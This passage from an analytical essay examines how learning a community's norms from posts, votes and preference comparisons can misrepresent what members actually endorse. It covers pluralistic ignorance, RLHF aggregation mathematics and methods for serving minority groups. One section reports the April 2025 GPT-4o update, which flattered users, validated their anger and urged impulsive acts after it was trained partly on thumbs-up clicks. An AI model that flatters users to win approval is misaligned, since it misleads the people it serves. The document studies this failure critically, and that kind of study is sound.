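Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people approve or disapprove of). Both influence behaviour. *Descriptive Social Norms as Underappreciated Sources of Social Control* (Cialdini, 2007) argues that researchers who look only at the perceived approval of friends and family overlook the effect of seeing what others do.

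The system needs to learn the injunctive norm, but a log of posts mostly shows the descriptive one. Suppose members of the weight-loss forum sign their posts with their current and target weights because everyone else does, and many think the habit is harmful. The signatures would still make accepted replies more alike, so DGRO could easily learn to add such signatures.

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that those others think everyone should (a normative expectation). A review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the preference to conform as conditional on these expectations. A member who would gladly stop signing with her weight if the others stopped behaves the same as one who thinks the signature is right. To tell them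 apart, a researcher has to ask what they expect of others, or change those expectations and see who stops.

This definition does not require the person to agree with the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

Acceptance is weak evidence partly because people misjudge what others think. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a view but go along with it because they wrongly believe that most others accept it. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a similar pattern in the early 1990s among Princeton students, who believed that the average student was more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were.

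Suppose that 400 of the 700 members of group A in the invented forum secretly agree with group B that gentle replies are better, but write direct ones because each believes that the rest of A expects bluntness. If all 1,000 members post one reply under their usual names, a learner sees 700 direct replies and 300 gentle ones, just as it would if everyone in A sincerely wanted directness. The signal, s, is 70 per cent in both cases, but the share of members who endorse direct replies, m, is 30 per cent when the 400 hide their view and 70 per cent when everyone in A is sincere. Comparing the people who replied with the full membership would not reveal the problem, because everyone replied.

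More data does not help either. The signal can be written as

s = m + b + random error

where b is the average gap between what members do and what they endorse. With 1,000 independent replies, the random error is typically about 1.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 it falls to 0.14. The gap b stays at 40 points. Gerard and Volkova stress that acceptance is a pattern that emerges over time and not a property of any single message. That deals with the stray upvote, but not with a mistake that hundreds of members share.

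Sanctions can also mislead, even though people seldom scold each other over a mere habit. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) showed in laboratory experiments that people also enforce norms they privately oppose, and explains that they do so to make their own compliance look sincere. One of the 400 might rebuke somebody for being too soft because she worries about seeming soft herself. A classifier trained on rebukes would classify her as a strong supporter of bluntness.

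Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that audiences are often quick to suspect such a motive, and they use experiments to identify when this happens. If the paper is right, other members may discount the rebuke, but a classifier that sees only the text has much less evidence of the motive behind it.

False enforcement is a poor explanation for anonymous votes, because a member can't impress people with a downvote if they don't know who cast it. It therefore probably affects Reddit scores less than signed replies or the decisions of known moderators. Pluralistic ignorance can still affect anonymous votes, since a member may vote for what she believes the forum wants.

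How far an unpopular norm spreads may depend on how much members see of each other. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, simulated a population in which a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. When every agent was connected to all the others, the norm could not take over. When agents saw only their immediate neighbours, it could establish itself locally and then spread. Adding fanatics or links between distant agents made that spread less likely. Anyone can read all of an open forum, but a member who looks at three threads a week is closer to an agent who sees only neighbours. The simulation shows that widespread compliance is possible with very little support, but not how often this happens in real forums.

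### Liking each reply without endorsing the pattern

Somebody can sincerely enjoy each of a hundred compliments without wanting an assistant that flatters everyone. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after completing its release.

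OpenAI added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to several reward signals it already used. It says the clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Such a shift can reverse a choice. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and two reward signals each score a candid answer and a flattering one.

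| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the flattering answer once the weight of the primary signal falls below 0.625, even though the two answers and the users' tastes have not changed.

OpenAI had tried the update in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users, and the small number of users who received it seemed to like it. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win clicks will do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI says the tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. Its offline evaluations also generally looked good, but none of its pre-deployment evaluations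 specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI attributes the failure to a combination of changes, including those involving the clicks, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, emphasised that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post gives figures for how much each change contributed, so the case does not show that adding the clicks alone would have produced the same model.

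### Endorsed norms can be bad ones

Asking people what they endorse would avoid many of these errors, but it does not settle what a system should learn. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each participant said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and hostile than Twitter's ranking. Almost all the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets came from people on that side.

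The researchers warn that twenty tweets are a small pool, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already chosen. They also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility between the parties, which made the feed much less hostile without making it more one-sided. The participants had not asked for this rule; the researchers added it because they wanted to reduce that hostility.

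A community can also sincerely endorse something dangerous. If most members of an eating-disorder forum believe that a five-day fast is good advice, their votes, replies and survey answers will all support it, and the advice will still be harmful. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that any correction has to come from outside the acceptance data, for instance from filtering the posts or adding safety measures after training. Somebody then has to decide which of the community's norms to overrule, because learning from behaviour cannot determine this.

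### Written rules are incomplete too

Votes are a flawed guide to a forum's norms, and its written rules are an incomplete one. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) compared the two using 11 million posts from 100 subreddits. It estimated how features of a post affect its odds of a high score, controlling for timing, community and the author's history. Posts that opened a broad discussion had about 43 per cent higher odds than narrow requests for help. Each standard deviation increase in readability raised the odds by about 40 per cent, while posts full of questions did worse.

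They then checked the communities' guidelines. Most rules concerned civility and formatting, and none of the communities they audited explained the stylistic choices that earned rewards. They call this a policy-practice gap. A language model given only the rules would have information about what to avoid but little about how to write a post that members like.

This gap is mostly an omission, though, and gives no reason to prefer votes where rules and votes conflict. A forum's rules mainly cover what it will not tolerate, while its scores mainly reflect what readers enjoy, so it can ban insults and also upvote readable posts. In the same study, toxicity lowered the odds of a high score by only about 5 per cent, so scores are a poor guide to civility. Newcomers had about 6 per cent lower odds of a high score than established members, which suggests that votes depend partly on who is writing.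 These estimates hold only if the researchers controlled for everything relevant, which they cannot be sure of with observational data.

### When a description becomes an instruction

Gerard and Volkova anticipate much of this criticism. They write that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent". They say DGRO describes how norms operate in practice and reflects the people most able or willing to take part. If that is all it does, the gap between acceptance and endorsement is no objection, because a description of what people do can be accurate even if some of them are breaking the rules.

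However, the method needs the stronger assumption that replies a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to match its preferences. Gerard and Volkova call this the acceptance-preference correspondence. They are inconsistent about what DGRO is for. Their abstract presents it as a practical way to align models where preference labels are unavailable or unsuitable, but they later advise treating it as an analytical tool unless there is explicit governance, community consent and a means of redress.

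Training uses the ranking to determine what the model will write, even if the ranking started as a record of what people tend to write. A researcher whose density estimate doesn't match the forum corrects the estimate. Direct preference optimization instead keeps the estimate fixed and adjusts the language model to make the reply with the higher estimated density more probable.

Even then, it matters how moderators use the model. If they run it privately to see how their forum would probably answer a newcomer, it only describes the forum, well or badly. If they connect it to an account that answers newcomers, it puts the norm into practice, and a newcomer who reads its blunt reply will reasonably conclude that people on the forum are blunt. If they use its density scores to remove unusual replies, they are enforcing the norm. Moderators can use the model to answer newcomers or remove replies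 without any new evidence that members endorse the norm.

The moderators could get some of that evidence with an anonymous poll. In the forum where 400 members hide their real view, 70 per cent of replies are direct, but only 30 per cent of members would say that a newcomer should receive a direct reply. A random sample of 300 honest answers would be enough to estimate the 30 per cent figure to within about 5 points.

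## How aggregation turns a majority preference into the single norm

Moderators could learn what members endorse from an honest poll, but a system trained on the results could still exaggerate the majority preference. Suppose all 1,000 members of the invented forum cast one honest vote each, and 70 per cent endorse direct replies. The share of members who endorse direct replies (m) and the share of the signal that favours them (s) are then both 70 per cent, but the share of the system's replies that are direct (q) can still be close to 100 per cent.

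### From 70 per cent of the votes to almost all of the replies

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the rewards of two replies into the probability that someone prefers the first. For a direct reply with reward r_D and a gentle one with reward r_G, it is

P(direct preferred) = e^(r_D) / (e^(r_D) + e^(r_G))

Training adjusts the rewards until this probability fits the votes. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that when a developer pools the votes of several groups, the best fit is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. Everyone in A prefers the direct reply and nobody in B does, so the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Setting the probability to 0.7 and solving for the difference between the rewards gives

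r_D − r_G = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

This step exaggerates nothing. The reward model predicts that 70 per cent of votes will favour the direct reply, which is correct.

The skew appears when the developer trains a language model to earn high rewards. Training also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the starting model writes both kinds of reply equally often, training maximises

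q × r_D + (1 − q) × r_G − β [ q ln(q / 0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.5) ]

The first two terms are the average reward, and the bracket is the KL divergence. At the maximum, a tiny change in q makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

(r_D − r_G) − β ln( q / (1 − q) ) = 0

Inserting the reward gap and rearranging gives the odds of a direct reply:

q / (1 − q) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

| Penalty strength (β) | Odds of a direct reply | Direct replies (q) |
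|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% |

The output matches the vote only when β is 1. When β is 0.1, a member of group B would see about one gentle reply in every 4,800. DPO uses the same β and has the same optimum if the developer trains on the individual votes.

A larger β does not reliably fix this, because it pulls the output towards the starting model, not the vote. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give the general formula, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/β). If the starting model has learned from the forum's posts and writes direct replies 70 per cent of the time, training with a β of 1 raises the share to 84 per cent. If a company has trained the starting model to be soothing and it writes direct replies only 10 per cent of the time, the same β gives 21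 per cent.

The formula goes wrong because the Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random variation. In a second hypothetical forum, all 1,000 members have the same taste but are a little erratic, so each picks the direct reply seven times out of ten. Writing only direct replies would suit everyone there, but in the first forum 300 people never want one. The pooled votes look the same in both forums, so the training program computes the same reward gap.

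### Ranking by density discards the proportions

DGRO loses even more information, because its training step ignores the size of the difference in density. Suppose that direct and gentle replies are equally uniform in style. A typical direct candidate is then preferred to a gentle one whether 51 or 90 of every 100 accepted replies are direct, so the pairs from a divided forum look the same as those from a nearly unanimous one.

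With votes, a 51 to 49 split would produce a reward gap of only 0.04, and even with a β of 0.1, about 60 per cent of replies would be direct. The direct reply wins every time in density pairs, so the matching reward gap is ln(1/0), which is infinite, and the share of direct replies keeps rising towards 100 per cent until the developer stops the training.

Sampling variation between real neighbourhoods weakens this effect a little. If each neighbourhood is a random sample of 150 replies from the 51 to 49 forum, direct replies form the majority in only about 56 per cent of neighbourhoods, so some pairs count against direct replies. This protection quickly disappears as the forum's majority grows. At 60 to 40, about 99 per cent of neighbourhoods have a direct majority, and at 70 to 30 practically all of them do.

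Density also depends on how alike a group's replies are. Suppose each embedding were a single number instead of several hundred, and that the two groups' replies formed two bell curves far apart. The density at the centre of a group is then proportional to

n / √(spread² + σ²)

where n is the number of replies, the spread is their standard deviation and σ is the width of the kernel. Let 70 direct replies have a spread of 2, because each member of A has their own way of being blunt. Let 30 gentle replies have a spread of 0.5, because members of B tend to open with the same few phrases. With σ at 0.5, the direct replies peak at about 34 and the gentle ones at about 42. The 30 beat the 70, and A would need about 75 of the 100 replies to draw level.

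The result depends heavily on the kernel width, σ. With σ = 2, the direct replies win by about 25 to 15. The median heuristic sets σ from the typical distance between replies, so here it would probably choose a value nearer to 2 than to 0.5, and a uniform minority may not win often in practice. But a developer might change σ, a technical setting, to improve accuracy on a benchmark, and nobody in the forum would know if this reversed the norm. Gerard and Volkova do not test for this. A developer could do so by recomputing the rankings at several widths and counting the pairs for which the winner changes.

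### Preference learning is not majority rule

Preference learning gives the higher reward to the kind of reply most people prefer when there are only two kinds, but it may not when there are three or more. People often describe it as majority rule, which is therefore not always accurate.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry preference learning ranks the alternatives by Borda count. An alternative's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the others, so a large win over one alternative can outweigh a narrow loss to another.

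The proof uses the fact that, in the best-fitting reward model, each alternative's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the alternative with the most actual wins receives the highest reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any alternative any reward.

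*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. The table shows how many people prefer each row's colour to each column's.

| | Over red | Over blue | Over green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
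| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Three of the five prefer blue to everything else, yet red wins 7 comparisons to blue's 6 because everyone prefers it to green. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons gives red a reward about 0.31 higher than blue's. If the language model starts out equally likely to answer red or blue, and β is 0.1, it would end up answering red about 21 times as often as blue. Without green in the comparisons, blue would have won.

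The same thing can happen in the weight-loss forum if the developer adds a third candidate, a bare link to the frequently asked questions. Suppose members of A rank the direct reply first, the gentle reply second and the link last, while members of B rank the gentle reply first, the link second and the direct reply last. With 700 members in A and 300 in B, the direct reply still wins, by 1,400 votes to 1,300. With 650 in A and 350 in B, the gentle reply wins by 1,350 to 1,300, although 65% of members prefer the direct one. The developer who picks the candidates therefore has some influence over the norm, even if every vote is honest.

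So the Borda count can protect a minority, but it does not measure how much an outcome matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for them but a serious loss for the students who need the money. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 10, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points but loses the vote by four to one.

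More comparisons would not reveal this, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion even for unlimited, error-free data. In one of its examples, three ways of answering have Borda scores of 4, 2 and 3 over three questions. The one that scores 3 is never the best answer to a question but has the highest total value, and preference learning does not select it.

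These results show what can happen, and some cases are harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every alternative, preference learning generally does rank alternatives by average benefit. They add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Oko and colleagues defend the usual method in a 2026 paper listed in the references of *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026). In their title, they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it does reasonably well at maximising total benefit.

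### A preferred reply need not be the only acceptable one

People can prefer one reply without objecting to the other. Many members of group A might think a gentle reply is proper but less useful than a direct one. A vote between the two would never reveal that, because it records only which reply each person prefers. The developer would then train the system on a norm of directness that hardly anyone holds.

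Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for acceptable answers that are lost when only one is chosen. They gave 20 Malaysian participants questions about subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three machine-written responses. The participants judged each response separately as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. Three people rated the responses to each of the 107 questions. For 85 questions (79.4 per cent), more than one response was accepted by at least two of the three raters, so keeping only the most accepted response would have discarded another with majority support.

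One question in the paper is when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957 and formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. Someone from Sabah may have good reason to answer 1963, and a reward model that keeps only 1957 would score her answer as wrong.

Choosing winners also made the responses look less equal in popularity. Response A won 57 questions, B won 36 and C won 14. Yet A had majority support in 79 questions, B in 80 and C in 73, so they were almost equally acceptable. The size of A's lead may also depend on how ties were broken, since two or more responses tied for first place in 44 questions.

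The 79.4 per cent figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of questions would still have had two or more responses with majority support. If all three people had to accept a response, the figure would fall to 21.5 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent for random acceptance.

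Chua and colleagues have other evidence that the participants did not accept responses carelessly. Those who accepted more responses were no more likely to choose unpopular ones, and the written reasons often make sense. In a question about using Malay in a private company, for instance, the most accepted response gave practical corporate advice, while another, which two of three raters accepted, explained the tension between national identity and the habits of private firms. The study shows that choosing a single winner can hide other acceptable answers, but with 20 participants and three ratings per question, it does not show how often this happens among Malaysians or anyone else. It also did not involve training a model, so it does not measure what a model would learn.

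A weight-loss forum could easily copy the study's format by asking its members whether each kind of reply is acceptable, instead of which they like best. If 850 of the 1,000 accepted a direct reply and 800 accepted a gentle one, the forum's norm would permit both, even though a majority preferred one of them.

### Should the majority decide?

A defender of the majority could reply that none of this is unfair, because the 700 outnumber the 300, everyone had a vote, and democracies settle harder questions the same way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue similarly that a language model should give the answer most people put first, if there is one, and they criticise RLHF for failing to do so.

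Their alternative is a voting rule called a maximal lottery. It assigns a probability to each answer so that no other set of probabilities would beat it in head-to-head majority votes. If one answer beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. If preferences form a cycle, in which a majority prefers red to blue, another prefers blue to green and a third prefers green to red, the rule can spread the probability over all three colours. In the invented forum, a maximal lottery would choose the direct reply every time. This would fix the problem with the Borda count but would amplify the majority's preference as far as possible.

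The majoritarian argument is strong when the system knows nothing about the person asking. Writing only direct replies gives 70 per cent of members the kind they want. Writing direct replies 70 per cent of the time, in proportion to the votes, would satisfy only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because many people would get the wrong kind by chance. The vote share is therefore a useful benchmark for detecting amplification, but a poor goal for the system. Members of B might reasonably accept the lower total in return for getting a gentle reply some of the time, though members of A would then get fewer of the direct replies they want.

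Majority rule is easiest to justify when one decision has to apply to everyone. A forum needs a single policy on before-and-after photographs, but it can reply differently to two members who each report a setback. Once the system can tell which reply each member wants, there is little reason to give everyone the one the majority prefers.

Another defence is that conditioning on context already protects subgroups. DGRO, for example, estimates density only over similar contexts. Suppose that half of the forum's threads are about stalled weight loss, where 95 per cent of members favour a direct reply, and half are about relapses, where 45 per cent do. The overall figure is still 70 per cent. A system that chose the more popular style for each type of thread would reply directly about weight loss and gently about relapses, and would satisfy 75 per cent of members on average instead of 70.

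That is a real gain, and it has some experimental support. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that learning rewards separately for groups with different preferences narrowed the gaps between them and improved accuracy across groups in a controlled setting. But using context protects a minority only if the context reveals the preference. If every thread has the same 70 to 30 split, looking at the thread does not help group B. And within each type of thread, the system still always gives the more popular reply, so in the relapse threads 45 per cent of members would now get a gentle reply they did not want.

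The way a system groups contexts matters too. Zhao and colleagues compare it to drawing electoral districts, since the same votes can produce different winners when the boundaries move. Their main theorem covers systems that learn the grouping as well as the answers. It shows that any method that learns only from comparisons will, in some cases, fall short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of answering strategies. An ordinary forum may never come near this worst case, but it means that better grouping cannot guarantee a good outcome as long as the data contain only comparisons.

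### Estimating the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each reply a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version estimates an average μ and a standard deviation τ for each reply, and calculates the probability that reply a beats reply b as

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(τ_a² + τ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Another version divides the reward scale into steps and estimates a probability for each. A wide range suggests that people judge the reply by different standards, and the range should not shrink to a point as more data arrive.

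They tested DPL on the HH-RLHF comparisons. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's training data did not show which half a pair came from. DPL detected the mixture. In the version with averages and standard deviations, the responses themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data and only 53 per cent for the two combined.

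The developer can also use the range to rank responses more cautiously, by the bottom 1 per cent of their possible rewards instead of by their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreak prompts, each with one safe response and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1 per cent of cases. Cautious ranking with the stepped version of DPL cut this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, because without it the same DPL model scored the harmful response higher in 32.1 per cent of cases, more often than the ordinary model did.

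In the forum, DPL would be most useful for warning the moderators that members disagree about direct replies. It would need comparisons with other kinds of reply to do this, because in the formula above a single pair determines only the ratio of the difference to the disagreement, so a small difference with little disagreement looks the same as a large difference with a lot. DPL also doesn't identify who disagrees. Cautious ranking could easily favour a third reply that nobody minds but nobody finds helpful, such as "Sorry to hear that, hang in there."

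### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues address the disagreement by learning a separate reward model for each group. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, does not need to know the groups in advance:

1. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. It retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
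3. It calculates which group's average reward is lowest under the current language model.
4. It trains the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting, then checks again which group is worst off.

To show the need for this, they trained a single reward model on two groups with different preferences and varied the groups' sizes. GPT-4 simulated the human annotators. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

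| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs as the ratio of majority to minority rises from 1:1 to 2:1. The majority can then grow fivefold with little further change, much as a winner-takes-all rule would predict. Accuracy below 50 per cent means that the reward model predicts the minority's preferences worse than chance.

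They then compared the trained language models with the original. In one test with a 10 to 1 split, the model trained on a single reward won 55.1 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1 per cent by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 and 60 per cent. The majority apparently lost nothing, and in the other tests it lost about a percentage point at most. But the tests used only 50 instructions and GPT-4 as judge, so differences of a few points could be noise. The two groups' wishes may also have been compatible, as in a smaller experiment where the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones.

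Direct and gentle replies are harder to combine. If each member gets 1 point for the kind of reply they want and 0 for the other, a model given max-min training would write half of its replies in each style. Only 50 per cent of members would then get the kind they want, compared with 70 per cent if every reply were direct. The split would be the same whatever the sizes of the groups, even if group B had 3 members instead of 300.

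A group that small also provides too little data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF worked poorly for minorities that made up less than about 20 per cent of the data, because it learned each group's rewards from that group's choices alone. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns what the groups share from everyone's choices and uses each group's own data only to learn how it differs. On film reviews with a 1 per cent minority, it raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with the 0.808 that training with the true rewards would have reached.

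In a test on school mathematics problems, the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. SharedRep-RLHF scored 0.288 against 0.137 for MaxMin-RLHF with a 5 per cent minority, but MaxMin-RLHF scored higher at 15 and 20 per cent. This may be because a larger minority has enough data of its own and gains less from sharing. Both methods must also identify the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the data sufficient for this can grow with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the relevant difference between the groups, so halving that difference could require 16 times as much data.

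Focusing on the worst-served group does not always help it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of combining groups' rewards. In one test, using the lowest group reward gave a fairness index of 0.99, but the worst-served group scored only 0.28. A rule that adapted the groups' weights gave an index of 0.97 and raised that group's score to 0.31. *APPA* (2026) also found that adaptive weights were consistently better for the worst-served group. A fairness index can be high when a system serves every group equally badly, so a developer should also check the lowest score.

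*MPO* (2025) uses less computation by combining models after their preference training, citing practical limitations of both max-min training and training on a weighted sum of rewards. Chua and colleagues object that a system can model every group's preferences accurately and still select a single response to each question, a problem that applies to all such methods. The weight-loss forum could avoid it by having the system draft both a direct and a gentle reply and letting the member who reported the setback choose which to open.

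## Why the active few stand in for the whole community

A poll of the weight-loss forum would count each of its 1,000 members once. A log of replies counts members once per reply, so someone who replies daily counts about thirty times as much as someone who replies monthly, and members who only read are not counted. If the frequent writers think differently from the others, the log misrepresents the community even when every reply is sincere.

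### A group's share of the signal

A group's share of the acceptance signal depends on its size, how often its members act and how many of their posts stay up. For group g, the formula is

share of g = (n_g × a_g × v_g) / Σ (n_h × a_h × v_h), summed over every group h

Here n is the number of members, a is the activity rate (say, replies per member per month) and v is the survival rate, the fraction of those replies still visible when the system learns from them.

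Suppose that a tenth of the members post 20 times as often as the rest, and that everyone's posts survive equally often. The survival rate then cancels out, and the busy tenth supplies

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 2 / 2.9 ≈ 69%

of the signal.

In the invented forum, each member of A writes one reply a month and each member of B writes one every two months. Moderators leave up 90 per cent of A's replies but only 80 per cent of B's, perhaps because their filter misreads how B's members write.

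| Group | Members | Replies written | Replies still visible | Share of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 700 | 630 | 84% |
| B | 300 | 150 | 120 | 16% |

B makes up 30 per cent of the members but supplies only 16 per cent of the signal, mostly because its members post less. Even if the survival rates were equal, B would supply only 17.6 per cent.

Unequal activity does not always distort the result. If every reply expresses its writer's own view, the share of the signal that favours direct replies is

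s = m + cov(w, x) / w̄

where m is the share of members who endorse direct replies, x is 1 for a member who endorses them and 0 for one who doesn't, w is the number of visible replies she contributes, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, cov(w, x), is zero when activity and opinion are unrelated. In the table it is 0.105 and w̄ is 0.75, which adds 14 points to the true 70 per cent and gives 84.

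The most active tenth may do little harm if its members are typical. If the 100 heavy posters were a random selection from the forum, s would usually be within about 3 points of 70 per cent. It would be 83 per cent if 90 of them belonged to A, and 57 per cent if only 50 did. In the latter case, the majority would lose influence.

### How concentrated posting and voting are

Accounts that had posted at least one severely toxic comment made up 3.1 per cent of active Reddit accounts over 18 months, yet they wrote 33.3 per cent of all content. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, take these figures from an earlier analysis by Kumar and colleagues. By these figures, the toxic accounts wrote about 16 times as much per account as the others, not far from the invented factor of 20.

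However, this way of sorting accounts is more likely to class frequent commenters as toxic, because somebody who writes 5,000 comments has far more opportunities to write a toxic one than somebody who writes five. The figures are therefore good evidence that a few per cent of accounts can write a third of a platform's content, but weaker evidence that hostile people comment more than friendly ones.

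A small minority of users seems to produce most political content, while the majority stays largely silent. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a consistent finding across periods, platforms and cultures.

The content of at least one large forum also leans further to one side than its members do. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, found that 74.4 per cent of the links shared on r/politics had a liberal leaning, while 58.6 per cent of active members called themselves liberal. They judged each link by the leaning of the news outlet, and r/politics only accepts links to approved outlets. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which outlets are approved rather than who posts.

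Voting is harder to study from outside because Reddit publishes a score for each post without naming the voters. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), Glenski, Johnston and Weninger estimated that only 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors voted on what they viewed, but noted that their data did not show this explicitly. The estimate is too old to use in the formula as a present-day activity rate.

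A much newer dataset covers votes in detail, but it comes from Moltbook, a social network whose participants are AI agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site between January and March 2026, and found that 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one participant has everything. It was 0.779 for posts and 0.935 for karma, the reputation score.

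Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that the agents ignored a general suggestion to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist they follow. Votes on Moltbook therefore depend heavily on how its operators word their instructions. Moltbook shows that a site can have a complete voting system and almost no usable votes, but its voting rates are not evidence of how many people vote on Reddit.

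### What members believe about one another

Across three studies by Lee and colleagues, 1,090 American adults estimated on average that a little over 40 per cent of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. The true figure, under the definition they had read, was 3.1 per cent. Participants in the first study were closer on volume, estimating that these accounts wrote 38 per cent of all content, when the actual figure was 33 per cent. Lee and colleagues infer that people see roughly as much toxic content as they expect but attribute it to far too many authors.

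The size of the error depends on how severe toxicity is defined. The 3.1 per cent figure counts only accounts that posted comments a classifier expected 90 per cent of people to find severely toxic. If the threshold is 50 per cent, 33.1 per cent of accounts qualify, and participants' estimate is only about 8 percentage points too high. Participants seem to have understood the stricter definition, since those in the second study were very good at identifying comments that met it.

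It is less clear that social media gave them the wrong idea. If it had, people who spent more time on Reddit should have made larger errors, but the first study found no significant relationship. Lee and colleagues suggest other causes, including news coverage and a general tendency to overestimate the size of small groups.

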